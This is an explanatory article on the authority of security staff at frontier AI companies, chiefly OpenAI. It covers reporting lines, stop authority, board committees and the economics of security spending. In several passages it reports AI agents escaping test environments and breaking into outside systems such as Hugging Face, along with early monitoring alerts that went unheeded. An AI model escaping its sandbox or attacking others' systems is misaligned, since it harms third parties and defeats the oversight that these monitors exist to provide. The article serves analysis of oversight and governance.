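# Authority and influence of security staff inside frontier AI companies

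## Who are the security staff, and what would it mean for them to have authority?

A frontier AI company builds AI models that are among the most capable in existence. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models. In 2026 the term "frontier AI company" usually refers to OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

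Security staff at these companies protect systems, models, secrets and data, and include the people who investigate leaks. Their work often slows down other employees. A researcher who has to request access to a dataset, or run an experiment without the internet, loses hours or days while competitors carry on. How far security staff can impose such restrictions, rather than only recommend them, became a public question in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools) left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

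### What they protect

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model. They are stored in files, so a company can keep them on guarded servers and monitor who accesses them.

Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods and designs that would help a rival build a comparable model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives an indication of their value. It reports that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. These secrets are hard to guard because they are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and a researcher can reveal one at a conference without copying a file.

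OpenAI's code illustrates how a company can lock up its model weights and still leave many of its methods readable. According to five unnamed people in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), the company kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone who could read the code could also see the details of many projects outside their own job. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not hold the model weights. Both accounts can be true.

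Security staff also protect user data, such as logs of ChatGPT conversations, and research infrastructure, the machines, networks and credentials used to train and test models. Since 2026 they have also had to consider the danger their companies' models pose to outsiders. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times story, lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic as companies whose models escaped test environments and attacked other organisations' systems.

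Each addition to the list of things security staff protect involves them more in their colleagues' daily work. Protecting the weights mostly affects the people who handle them. Protecting algorithmic secrets means limiting what researchers may read and whom they may talk to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that, at the highest levels of protection, securing these secrets will conflict with productivity more than securing weights does. Protecting people outside the company means restricting the experiments researchers run.

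### The jobs

Job advertisements are the best public guide to what security staff do all day.

Infrastructure security engineers build the technical controls that protect a company's systems. Anthropic describes a team that defines how people and programs prove their identity on its training infrastructure and designs the cryptography that protects model weights. Anthropic's *Engineering Manager, Cloud Security* calls for someone to design controls over weights, customer data and training datasets. Such engineers can presumably decide a good deal alone within the systems they own, such as how long a login credential lasts or which settings a new project starts with. Beyond those systems, they need cooperation. Anthropic wants the manager to work with product and research teams so that security requirements enter a design early, and to build a culture that balances "security rigor with development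 velocity". Product security engineers do similar work on the software that customers use, including fixing flaws that outsiders report.

Some of this work amounts to persuading people with experiments. One role on the jobs board of the venture capital firm Index Ventures involves testing new controls and measuring how much they reduce productivity. One prototype would let researchers use a model without direct access to its raw weights.

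Detection and response engineers watch for intrusions and manage the company's response. Anthropic's *Security Engineer, Detection & Response* describes an engineer who leads the response to incidents ranging from outside attacks to insider threats, and takes turns on call. An engineer in this role can write a detection rule, open an investigation and wake colleagues at night without anyone's permission. In many companies, responders can also suspend a login or disconnect a laptop during an incident. Halting a large training run is a much bigger step, and Anthropic does not list it among the role's duties.

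Insider-risk investigators look for employees or contractors who leak, steal or damage what they have access to. OpenAI was advertising for one by January 2024, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*. In OpenAI's more recent job posting, *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response*, the engineer tunes the rules that flag suspicious access, supplies evidence to the human resources and legal departments, and is responsible for "influencing controls", which suggests less authority than setting them. OpenAI also asks candidates to weigh preventive controls against "user friction" and names "enabling researchers" among the security team's tenets. An investigator can therefore learn a great deal about a colleague without having the authority to decide what to do about it.

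Security leaders set the priorities of these teams and argue for them among executives. The chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive responsible for a company's information security; at OpenAI, this is Dane Stuckey. A CISO can normally decide how the security team spends its time, but a measure that slows another department usually needs the consent of that department's head or of someone above them both.

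### Three groups that news reports run together

Security staff are a different group from safety researchers, who study how models behave and often work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom its security team had investigated. Tomek Korbak was on the safety team, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, and Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on alignment. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times, OpenAI's security officers suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside researcher and asked them to unlock their personal phones. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information, which they dispute. The case set researchers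 who wanted more cooperation with outsiders against a security team that was policing what outsiders could learn.

Security-minded employees are another group. They work outside the security team, often as researchers, and press the company for stronger security. Leopold Aschenbrenner was one of them. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* places him on OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on keeping future, far more capable AI under control. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* therefore correctly calls him a safety researcher by occupation. But the memo he says OpenAI fired him for was about foreign actors stealing weights and algorithmic secrets, and he had no security job from which to act on it.

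Confusing safety researchers with security staff changes how a story reads. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* treats Aschenbrenner's case and those of the three researchers fired in 2026 as part of one long tension between safety advocacy and tight control over information. But Aschenbrenner's memo asked for tighter control. It would be wrong to count any of the four as security staff whom the company silenced.

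People outside a company sometimes can't tell which group an employee belongs to. DT Next describes emails in which two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. That is both a safety and a security concern, and the story does not give the employees' jobs. Their treatment is therefore stronger evidence of how executives handled a warning than of how executives treat the security team.

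### Authority, influence and the right to stop

As an ordinary example, suppose a security engineer notices that a research cluster, a large group of linked computers where researchers train and test models, can reach the open internet. She wants to cut the connection, but the researchers use it to download software and data, and they have a deadline.

Influence is the ability to change decisions that someone else makes. If she has only influence, she writes to the head of research, explains the danger, and perhaps shows that a local copy of the software would delay the team by only a day. If he says no, the connection stays. Authority is a recognised right to decide or to stop something. If she has authority over the network rules, she closes the connection herself, and the researchers have to persuade her to grant an exception.

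Stop authority is the right to halt a training run, test or release without the agreement of the people running it. Suppose a security engineer objects to a connection that an experiment is already using, and stopping the experiment would throw away a week of work. An engineer with stop authority can end it that night and explain in the morning. Many engineers are technically able to stop an experiment, but they have stop authority only if the company would back them afterwards.

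Something close to this happened in July 2026. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post of 18 August, that immediately after the Hugging Face incident it paused frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case what work could resume. The post shows that OpenAI can impose such a pause, but doesn't specify whether a security engineer, the CISO or the company's president ordered it.

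The same post sets out the clearest written stop authority that any of these companies has described for its staff on call. When OpenAI's monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a real change from having to prove danger before stopping an activity. However, security staff share this authority with the researchers, and it begins with an automated alarm, so it doesn't apply when an engineer is worried but no alarm has gone off.

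Staff may also have the right to stop work but choose not to use it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing the company's technical account, reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious agent activity on 27 June 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and that on-call staff judged that the evaluation could continue.

### Four signs of weight

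Outsiders seldom learn the outcome of a request like the engineer's, but they can look for four things that tend to accompany influence inside a company.

1. Who decides, and who reports to whom. A CISO who answers to the chief executive or the board can carry a refused request upwards, while one who answers to the head of a product division may have nowhere to take it. Such facts can be ambiguous. Two unnamed people told AsiaOne that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive who oversees product development, had taken charge of securing the company's internal systems. Security may have gained a powerful sponsor there, or product may have gained control of security.

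2. People, money and computing power. One of those two people said that Sottiaux had moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August 2026. OpenAI puts the cost of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power that it monitors. Computing power is a good measure, because researchers want the same machines. Both figures show what leaders were willing to spend once they saw a problem, which is not quite the same as what security staff could have obtained by asking.

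3. Occasions when security delayed something valuable. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and OpenAI later wrote that it had restarted a large training run on 28 August, after holding it back until new safety and security requirements were in place. Delays like these cost real money in a race. They would count for more if they had come before a public break-in, at the request of security staff.

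4. What happened to those who objected. The objector may get the change, get a polite reply and nothing else, or lose the job. The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives say that the executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could ship on time. Dismissals are the hardest outcomes to read, because the company and the former employee usually give different reasons.

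### How the evidence can mislead

Company posts are precise about rules and dates, and companies face consequences for false statements in them, but the company chooses what to include. In a statement of 9 October 2026, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces, OpenAI wrote that its investigation had found a breach of trust going beyond what the three researchers it had fired had made public. It gave no details, so nobody outside the company can check the claim. Companies also write job advertisements to attract applicants, and these are better evidence of duties than of what happens when a research director refuses to comply.

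Leaked emails are valuable because people wrote them before they knew how things would turn out. But the leaker chooses which ones a reporter sees, and warnings that came true are far more likely to reach a newspaper than warnings that came to nothing. A collection of leaked warnings will therefore make the people who wrote them look more prescient, and the executives more careless, than the full inbox would. In response to the emails in DT Next, OpenAI said it takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, though it also recognised "a need to move faster".

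Former employees can speak on the record and describe undocumented meetings, but each saw only part of the company, and some left angry. Their accounts also depend on the job they held. David Robinson, who argued after leaving OpenAI that its safety culture is broken, had been Safety Transparency Lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, so his testimony bears on the security team only indirectly. Unnamed sources are harder to assess, because five who agree may be independent witnesses or may be repeating a story they heard from one another.

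Documents from lawsuits and criminal cases have an advantage over social media posts because the other side can contest them, but they still present one party's case. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, and the charging document includes images from surveillance video. If the charge holds up, the insider threat at OpenAI was real, but we would still know little about whether anyone in security had asked for tighter controls and been overruled. News reports can also come from a party to a lawsuit. The New York Times, whose reporters viewed and described the employees' emails, is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright, as its story discloses. Both companies deny the claims.

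Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, because its staff have talked to reporters more than staff at other companies have, and because the Hugging Face incident drew journalists and investigators to it. Silence from another company may mean that its security staff win their arguments, or that those who lose keep quiet. Outsiders also cannot check the resulting security directly. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker noted that the companies do not state their security levels publicly. The speaker estimated that most were finishing the second of RAND's five levels and moving into the third, which is meant to hold against criminal syndicates and insiders.

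## Who makes the security decisions at each company?

The person with the security title may not make the security decisions. At OpenAI, employees say that the president makes many of them together with the CISO, and a product executive leads the latest effort to secure the company's internal systems. The unusual part of Anthropic's arrangement is how the company chooses its directors.

### OpenAI's security leaders

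Matt Knight joined OpenAI in 2020 as its first security hire, when it was a small research lab preparing to launch the language model GPT-3. Dane Stuckey joined in October 2024 from the data analytics company Palantir, where he had been chief information security officer for more than six years.

Reports differ on which titles Stuckey and Knight held at OpenAI. SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO* says Stuckey became CISO and worked alongside Knight, the head of security. Storyboard18 (2026) calls Knight vice president and CISO in its report on his resignation in January 2026. SecurityWeek's version is probably more reliable for the period after Stuckey arrived, because it draws on Stuckey's own announcement. In his last years at OpenAI, Knight also led work on security products, and he left after launching Aardvark, which uses AI to strengthen software defences.

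That left Stuckey as the senior security executive. OpenAI still described its security programme as his in its reply to a Reuters investigation, which AsiaOne published and NDTV ran as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*.

Anonymous OpenAI employees told the New York Times that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Stuckey made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved. People below the executive level may not see everything Altman does, however. In the reply that DT Next carries, an OpenAI spokesperson defended the company's commitment to safety but did not address who makes security decisions. It is also unclear from the story whether Stuckey reports to Brockman, Altman or someone else.

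Brockman, who makes many of OpenAI's security decisions, also has to worry about sales. In the summer of 2026 he took over more of the company's business after the departure of Fidji Simo, who had overseen much of it. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI hires Dali Rajic as CRO*, one of Brockman's first major appointments in that wider role was a new chief revenue officer, and the company said its next phase would need a "relentless focus" on showing customers measurable results.

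This could help or hurt security staff. If Brockman agrees with a security engineer that a research cluster should lose its internet connection, he can probably make that happen across several departments in a day, while a CISO acting alone would have to persuade each department head. If he disagrees, the engineer has been overruled by someone with a direct interest in shipping on time, and few people at the company outrank Brockman.

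The product executive is Thibault Sottiaux. His initiative to secure OpenAI's internal systems doesn't necessarily mean that he replaced Stuckey, since a CISO can set the requirements while someone with more engineers carries them out. But according to one of Reuters' unnamed sources, Sottiaux reassigned production engineers to security work in August. A CISO without that power has to ask another executive for engineers.

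Stuckey does seem able to get action on problems that reach him. In September 2026 the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private chat logs on a compromised device. Its analyst Patrick Wardle told the New York Times that the report stalled in OpenAI's official programme for such reports and reached the right engineers only after he contacted friends at the company and Stuckey directly. This is a fairly easy test of a CISO's influence, though, since fixing a bug like this seldom delays a launch.

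Some of OpenAI's other security appointments have little to do with protecting OpenAI. The new revenue chief, Dali Rajic, came from the cybersecurity firm Wiz, and Brockman said his background would be useful as businesses consider how to adopt more cyber-capable models and defend against them. In November 2026 OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, a former US Secretary of the Army, to advise on how AI can strengthen national and cyber security. OpenAI now sells cybersecurity, and an executive can be enthusiastic about selling it but still resist controls on the company's own researchers.

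### The board's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to advise the full board on "critical safety and security decisions", which gave the committee influence but no authority.

In September 2024 OpenAI announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee would gain the authority, together with the full board, to delay a model's release until safety concerns had been addressed.

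The committee can stop a release, but its authority has two limits that matter for security staff. First, it applies to releases, and the Hugging Face incident happened during an internal test, before there was any release to delay. Second, under the 2024 arrangement, company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. If those leaders have overruled a security engineer, the committee may hear only their side unless the engineer or the CISO can reach it independently.

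Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff took their security concerns to the company's top leaders and directors, and that some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. At least one director would have had the expertise to understand such concerns: Paul Nakasone, who joined the board in June 2024, had run the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service. Having an expert on the board makes the directors more likely to understand a warning, but they still have to decide whether to overrule the managers who brief them.

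### Was the Preparedness team dissolved?

OpenAI's Preparedness team evaluates whether its models could cause severe or catastrophic harm. It is separate from the security team, but its findings can put security engineers who want tighter controls in a much stronger position. For example, when OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that its model Astra might reach a critical level of cyber capability, it applied its strictest security rules to any work involving the model.

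The team's former head, Aleksander Madry, had already moved to a job related to AI reasoning in 2024. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity. Altman warned that the job would be stressful (Rogelberg 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*). Altman wanted the new head to work on helping cybersecurity defenders without helping attackers, on the release of biological capabilities, and on the safety of systems that can improve themselves.

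Eight months later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved the centralised team. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said that its research leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a company can break up a central team, keep all its people and duties, and truthfully say that the work continues. In its reply, OpenAI described three leads under a head of safety. ETV Bharat's summary of the reply doesn't mention the head of preparedness the company had been recruiting.

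Neither account gives enough detail to tell whether this weakened the work. A single head of preparedness could take a finding about cyber capability straight to the executives, with no other responsibilities to protect. A lead who reports to Jain has to go through someone who handles many other safety problems, although Jain may also have more influence with the executives than a specialist would. The important questions are who signs the finding that a model has crossed a threshold, and whether anyone responsible for the launch can change it.

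The person who judges how dangerous a model is and the person who protects the systems it runs on work in different parts of the company. If Jain's staff and Stuckey's staff disagree about whether a test environment is strong enough for a new model, someone above both of them has to decide. If the employees' account is right, that person may well be Brockman.

### Anthropic's board and its trust

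Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Narasimhan will be familiar with holding back a valuable product, because Novartis cannot sell a drug until regulators are satisfied that it is safe. But neither man's main career was in computer security, so the committee will probably rely heavily on what Anthropic's staff tell it.

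The arrangements above the committee are stranger. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, the company sets out how different groups will elect its directors:

- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors.
- Anthropic's seven co-founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.
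- Other employees will receive a class of shares that lets them vote only on certain limited matters.

The co-founders also hold the top management jobs. Dario Amodei is chief executive and a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei is president and chair of the board. If a security dispute reached the board, she would chair the discussion, even if the dispute was about her own decision.

The trust gives outsiders a way to push back that most companies don't have, but it is slow. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees cannot directly dismiss Dario Amodei. They would have to replace directors, and the new directors would then have to dismiss him. That might work against a chief executive who neglected security for a year, but it would be too slow to help an engineer who wanted to stop an experiment that night.

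Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic warns investors that pursuing this purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. If shareholders complained about a launch postponed for security reasons, the board could point to that warning. But the duty to balance these interests also leaves directors plenty of room to go ahead with a launch.

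### Google, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta built large security departments long before they became frontier AI companies, and their AI labs are only part of what those departments protect. This gives security staff some independence from the labs. A security engineer in Google's central department, for example, may have a manager whose bonus and reputation don't depend on the next model from Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab. But the central department may know less about how researchers use a training cluster, and its leaders also have to protect email, phones and advertising systems.

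A company with a large security department can still lose secrets. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China.

Final authority is easier to identify at Meta and xAI, because Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes and Elon Musk controls xAI. A security leader at either company would rarely need anyone's support beyond Zuckerberg's or Musk's, and would have little reason to expect the board to reverse either man's decision.

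### What a reporting line settles

Return to the security engineer who wants to disconnect a research cluster from the internet, and suppose that the head of research has refused.

The reporting line determines who hears about the refusal next. The security employee tells her manager, who may tell the CISO, who may tell his own boss. At each step someone decides whether the problem is worth arguing over. If the CISO's boss has the same deadline as the head of research, the CISO can take the matter further only by going over his boss's head, and few people can do that often without losing their jobs.

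A CISO may brief the board every quarter and still have no director who will reverse a refusal concerning one cluster. Boards mostly act through the chief executive, by asking questions, demanding a plan or, in extreme cases, replacing him. These methods suit problems that last for months, such as a company habitually testing models in weak environments. An urgent dispute needs someone close to the work who can approve a request that night, and at OpenAI a short reporting line to Brockman might therefore help more than a formal one to the board.

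Other executives may also control the budget and staff that security needs. A CISO can report to the chief executive and still need the head of infrastructure to lend engineers, or the head of research to give up computing power for monitoring.

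## Why would a company overrule its own security staff?

The head of research who refuses to disconnect the cluster may understand the danger, but he has a deadline, and the harm the engineer describes may never happen. Most refusals probably have ordinary reasons like these, and some are justified.

### Fifteen minutes a day

Suppose a security team wants researchers to use a locked-down machine whenever they handle sensitive code, and this takes each of 400 researchers 15 minutes a day. The company then loses 100 hours of research a day. If an hour of a researcher's time is worth $500 to the company (an invented figure, like the others), the control costs $12.5 million over a year of 250 working days, not counting the price of the machines.

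Researchers notice the inconvenience of a security control on the first morning and complain to their managers. If the control prevents a theft, nobody can point to the benefit, because the year looks the same as one in which no thief tried. Executives therefore get thanked the same week for removing the control but have no visible result to show for keeping it.

Security measures can be made less disruptive, though. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, an online post, recommends finding out which websites employees use before cutting off their internet access, then replacing those sites one at a time, for example with a downloaded copy of Wikipedia. A company that wants a safer way to handle model weights could give engineers a rough version, hear that it causes "too much friction", and let them go back to the old way while the security team improves it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*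 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims for data centres that could withstand the most capable state attackers, but even it states that the standards must be "productivity-optimised". If the security team in the example gets the delay down to five minutes, the company loses 33 hours a day instead of 100, and the head of research has much less to object to.

### How much security is worth buying?

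Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, set out the standard model of this decision. Their model has four quantities:

- *v* is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company does nothing more.
- *z* is the amount the company spends on extra security.
- *S(z, v)* is the probability that an attack succeeds after that spending.
- *L* is the company's loss from a breach, multiplied by the probability that someone attempts one.

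The company chooses its spending *z* to maximize (*v* − *S*)*L* − *z*, which is the expected loss it avoids minus that spending. At the best *z*, the last dollar of spending prevents one dollar of expected loss.

Each further dollar spent on security reduces the risk of a breach by less than the one before. A simple formula with this property is *S* = *v*/(α*z* + 1), where *v* is the risk before the spending, *S* is the risk after spending *z* dollars, and α measures how much protection a dollar buys. Suppose *v* is 0.2 and α is 1/$10 million, so that the first $10 million halves the risk. If someone is certain to attempt a theft, and a successful one would cost the company $1 billion, then *L* is $1 billion. The best spend is (√(*v*α*L*) − 1)/α, which is (√20 − 1) × $10 million, or about $34.7 million. This reduces the risk of a breach from 20% to about 4.5%.

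A company that gets this decision exactly right therefore still leaves a 4.5% chance of disaster. An engineer who knows how to reduce it to 3% will be overruled, and from the company's point of view she should be. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for this formula and one other family of formulas, the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% of the loss the company would expect with no extra security. In the example it is 17%.

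However, the company is counting only its own losses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, notes that people who steal a model would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage its developer to release it safely. If they use it to attack hospitals, the hospitals bear most of the damage. Suppose outsiders' losses raise the total from $1 billion to $10 billion. The best amount to spend on security would then be about $131 million, which would lower the risk to about 1.4%.

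| Spending on extra security | Risk of a breach | Company's expected loss | Everyone's expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 20% | $200 million | $2 billion |
| $34.7 million (best for the company) | 4.5% | $45 million | $447 million |
| $131 million (best for everyone) | 1.4% | $14 million | $141 million |

Moving from the second row to the third would cost the company another $97 million and save it about $31 million. Everyone together would save about $306 million. A chief executive who declines is doing what shareholders would want, but the public is worse off.

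These numbers are illustrations. Nobody knows the probability that a foreign intelligence service could copy a frontier model, and α is a guess. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because Gordon and Loeb show that the best level of spending rises with *L* whenever their basic assumptions about *S* hold. Some of the harm to outsiders also ends up harming the company. According to the Reuters investigation, which The Indian Express also ran, state, local and federal officials, including the White House, scrutinised OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. Fines, lawsuits and investigations raise the loss that a company counts as its own.

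Gordon and Loeb also left out several things that matter at a frontier AI company. The firm in their model makes a single decision at one moment, so it can't fall behind competitors while it installs the controls. They did not intend the model to cover catastrophic losses, which are what worry people most about advanced AI. They also say they did not model conflicts of interest between senior management and the CISO. The model can therefore explain why a company that weighs the costs properly would refuse some security requests, but not whether the executives in a particular dispute weighed them properly.

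Gordon and Loeb's other family of formulas suggests a less comfortable reason for refusing. In these, *S* = *v* raised to the power (α*z* + 1), which makes very exposed information extremely expensive to protect. With the same α, $10 million cuts a 20% risk to 4% but a 90% risk only to 81%. Above some level of vulnerability, the best spend is zero, and in one of their examples that level is about 70%. An executive might think of algorithmic secrets this way. Hundreds of people know them and some of those people will move to competitors, so tighter security might seem to make everyone's work harder for too little benefit.

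Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, disputes this in *Lock down the labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thinks only dozens of people at a company need to know the key details of a given breakthrough. He also points out that quantitative trading firms keep their secrets, even though an employee could give away a firm's advantage in an hour's conversation. The comparison is a good one, but trading firms didn't grow out of a university culture in which researchers published their methods, and AI companies still use some of that openness to attract staff.

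### The cost of slowing down alone

Harm to outsiders can't be the whole explanation, because companies don't always guard their own trade secrets well, even though they bear much of the loss when someone steals them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, gives strong product security alongside weak protection of trade secrets as an example of a mismatch that a narrow audit could miss. It reports that thieves have taken AI research from at least two frontier companies, and that there are probably many more cases that aren't public.

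Competition helps to explain this. If two companies both adopt a control that slows research by 10%, neither gains on the other, but if only one does, it falls behind and may lose customers and researchers. Each company is therefore tempted to skip the control whatever it expects the other to do. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons. He argues that the United States would do better to keep its lead while working at 90% speed than to work at full speed and have everything stolen. That comparison is too stark, because leaks are usually partial and controls stop only some of them. But he has identified an important difference between one company's interests and the industry's. If a Chinese developer copies OpenAI's methods, Google and Anthropic face the new competitor too, but only OpenAI would have been slowed by the control that could have prevented it.

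Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote in a post quoted by Reuters that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". He was describing executives' incentives without having been in their meetings, and he doesn't appear to have held a security job. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a statement acknowledging that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any single lab from slowing down alone. They were writing about the pace of AI development, though, and a lab acting alone could adopt a security control that takes researchers a few minutes a day much more easily than it could pause training.

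An agreement between the companies would be the obvious solution, but they would have trouble checking that everyone kept to it. AI Lab Watch, which criticises the companies' safety plans, points out that a company can't simply demonstrate its level of security, even if it wants to, so its competitors will reasonably worry that it is cutting corners. A company can see when a rival releases a model, but not whether the rival's researchers used locked-down machines to build it.

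Still, companies do sometimes slow down even when competitors don't. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic had argued days earlier that its own safeguards were solid enough that it did not need to pause. So competitive pressure leaves executives some choice, and an executive who cites it as the reason for refusing a modest control is probably overstating it.

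### Which controls are excessive?

Even well-meaning executives have to judge the security team's requests, and they can't easily tell a well-founded one from an overcautious one. The team usually knows more about the danger than they do, and a year without a known theft could mean that the controls worked, that nobody tried, or that someone succeeded undetected.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND define five levels of protection for algorithmic secrets. They think the two lowest impose a minimal burden and mostly match what the industry already regards as good practice. The third adds formal data classification, programmes to detect insider threats and networks divided into separate parts, and a company could probably adopt it without changing beyond recognition. The top two could mean isolated facilities, government-standard vetting, and limits on where researchers travel and whom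 they talk to. The researchers don't say which level a company should choose. But an executive who refuses the lowest levels has a much weaker excuse than one who refuses the highest, which the company might not be able to achieve without government help.

### When the security staff are wrong

Security staff also have skewed incentives. Their colleagues will blame them for a breach, but rarely for a model that shipped a month late. In Gordon and Loeb's terms, they are rewarded for reducing *S* while other departments pay much of *z*. No finite amount of spending brings the risk to zero, so they can always ask for another control. If they could impose every control they wanted, the company might spend far more than even the third row of the table would justify.

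Security staff can also overestimate or underestimate the danger. The Washington Times (2024) reported a story from Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, who had heard from an insider about a security official at an AI lab. The official was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese models resembling the lab's work had appeared. That is poor reasoning, since a thief has good reason to hide the theft. The story reached the newspaper through at least two people, so it is weak evidence about that lab, but it shows how a researcher could be right to press for more security than the security team wants.

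The strongest reason to overrule security staff is that they may protect secrecy at the expense of safety. Outside evaluators can discover that a model is dangerous, but they often need deep access to do so. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that such access can increase the risk of leaks, and that evaluators who work for several companies could carry knowledge from one to another. The paper recommends confidentiality agreements and technical safeguards, but notes that the employees who know how to set these up may not have time. A security officer in that position might refuse access simply because refusing is quicker than arranging it safely. The refusal would prevent leaks, but outside evaluators would also miss dangers they needed that access to find.

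*Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique of his essays, argues that treating AI security as a matter of national defence makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. This is a reason to be suspicious of some arguments for secrecy, but not much of a reason to leave model weights where criminals can copy them, which would be a bad idea even without a race between countries.

A company shouldn't give its security staff the last word on everything. The case for letting them stop something is strongest when the harm would be irreversible and fall on people outside the company, and when stopping would cause little disruption. An engineer who wants to cut a cluster's outside connection for a day, while her colleagues make a local copy of the software, has a very good case. If she wanted to cut it for six months, the head of research would be right to ask for much more evidence.

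### What makes companies spend more

Business customers can refuse to buy from a company that might leak their data. This gives the company a reason to protect its products, but a bank that uses ChatGPT has little reason to ask who can read OpenAI's research code. The mismatch described in *Frontier AI Auditing* is roughly what one would expect if most of the pressure came from customers. There is little evidence that customers have changed how companies protect their research. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost of its new monitoring on to customers, according to The Next Web.

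Theft by rivals should be a stronger motive, because the company itself loses and known thefts show that the threat is real. But it can lead a company to spend money in ways that don't help research security. OpenAI's security news page lists a post of 30 September 2026 on disrupting a coordinated "distillation" campaign. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A company fights it mainly by monitoring customers' accounts, which does nothing to limit what an employee can download.

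A stock-market listing could make a company either more or less likely to overrule its security staff. Shareholders can sue a company that hides a serious breach, and a theft just before a listing could be ruinous. But Reuters reported that extra layers of security could slow development and complicate the listings that OpenAI and Anthropic plan. OpenAI doesn't expect to be profitable until at least 2030, according to The Next Web, so every extra cost is hard to explain to investors. Neither report shows a company tightening or loosening a particular control because of its listing.

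Government contracts could matter more, because a defence ministry can make security a condition of buying. But its conditions might cover only the systems it uses, and not the company's research clusters. There is little public evidence that contracts have changed how any of these companies protects its research. Governments have also asked companies for voluntary commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on the commitments they had made, and the protection of model weights had the lowest average score, at 22.9%. That figure probably understates what companies do, because a company that protects its weights well but says little about how would also score badly.

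## Can a security requirement stop a model from being trained or released?

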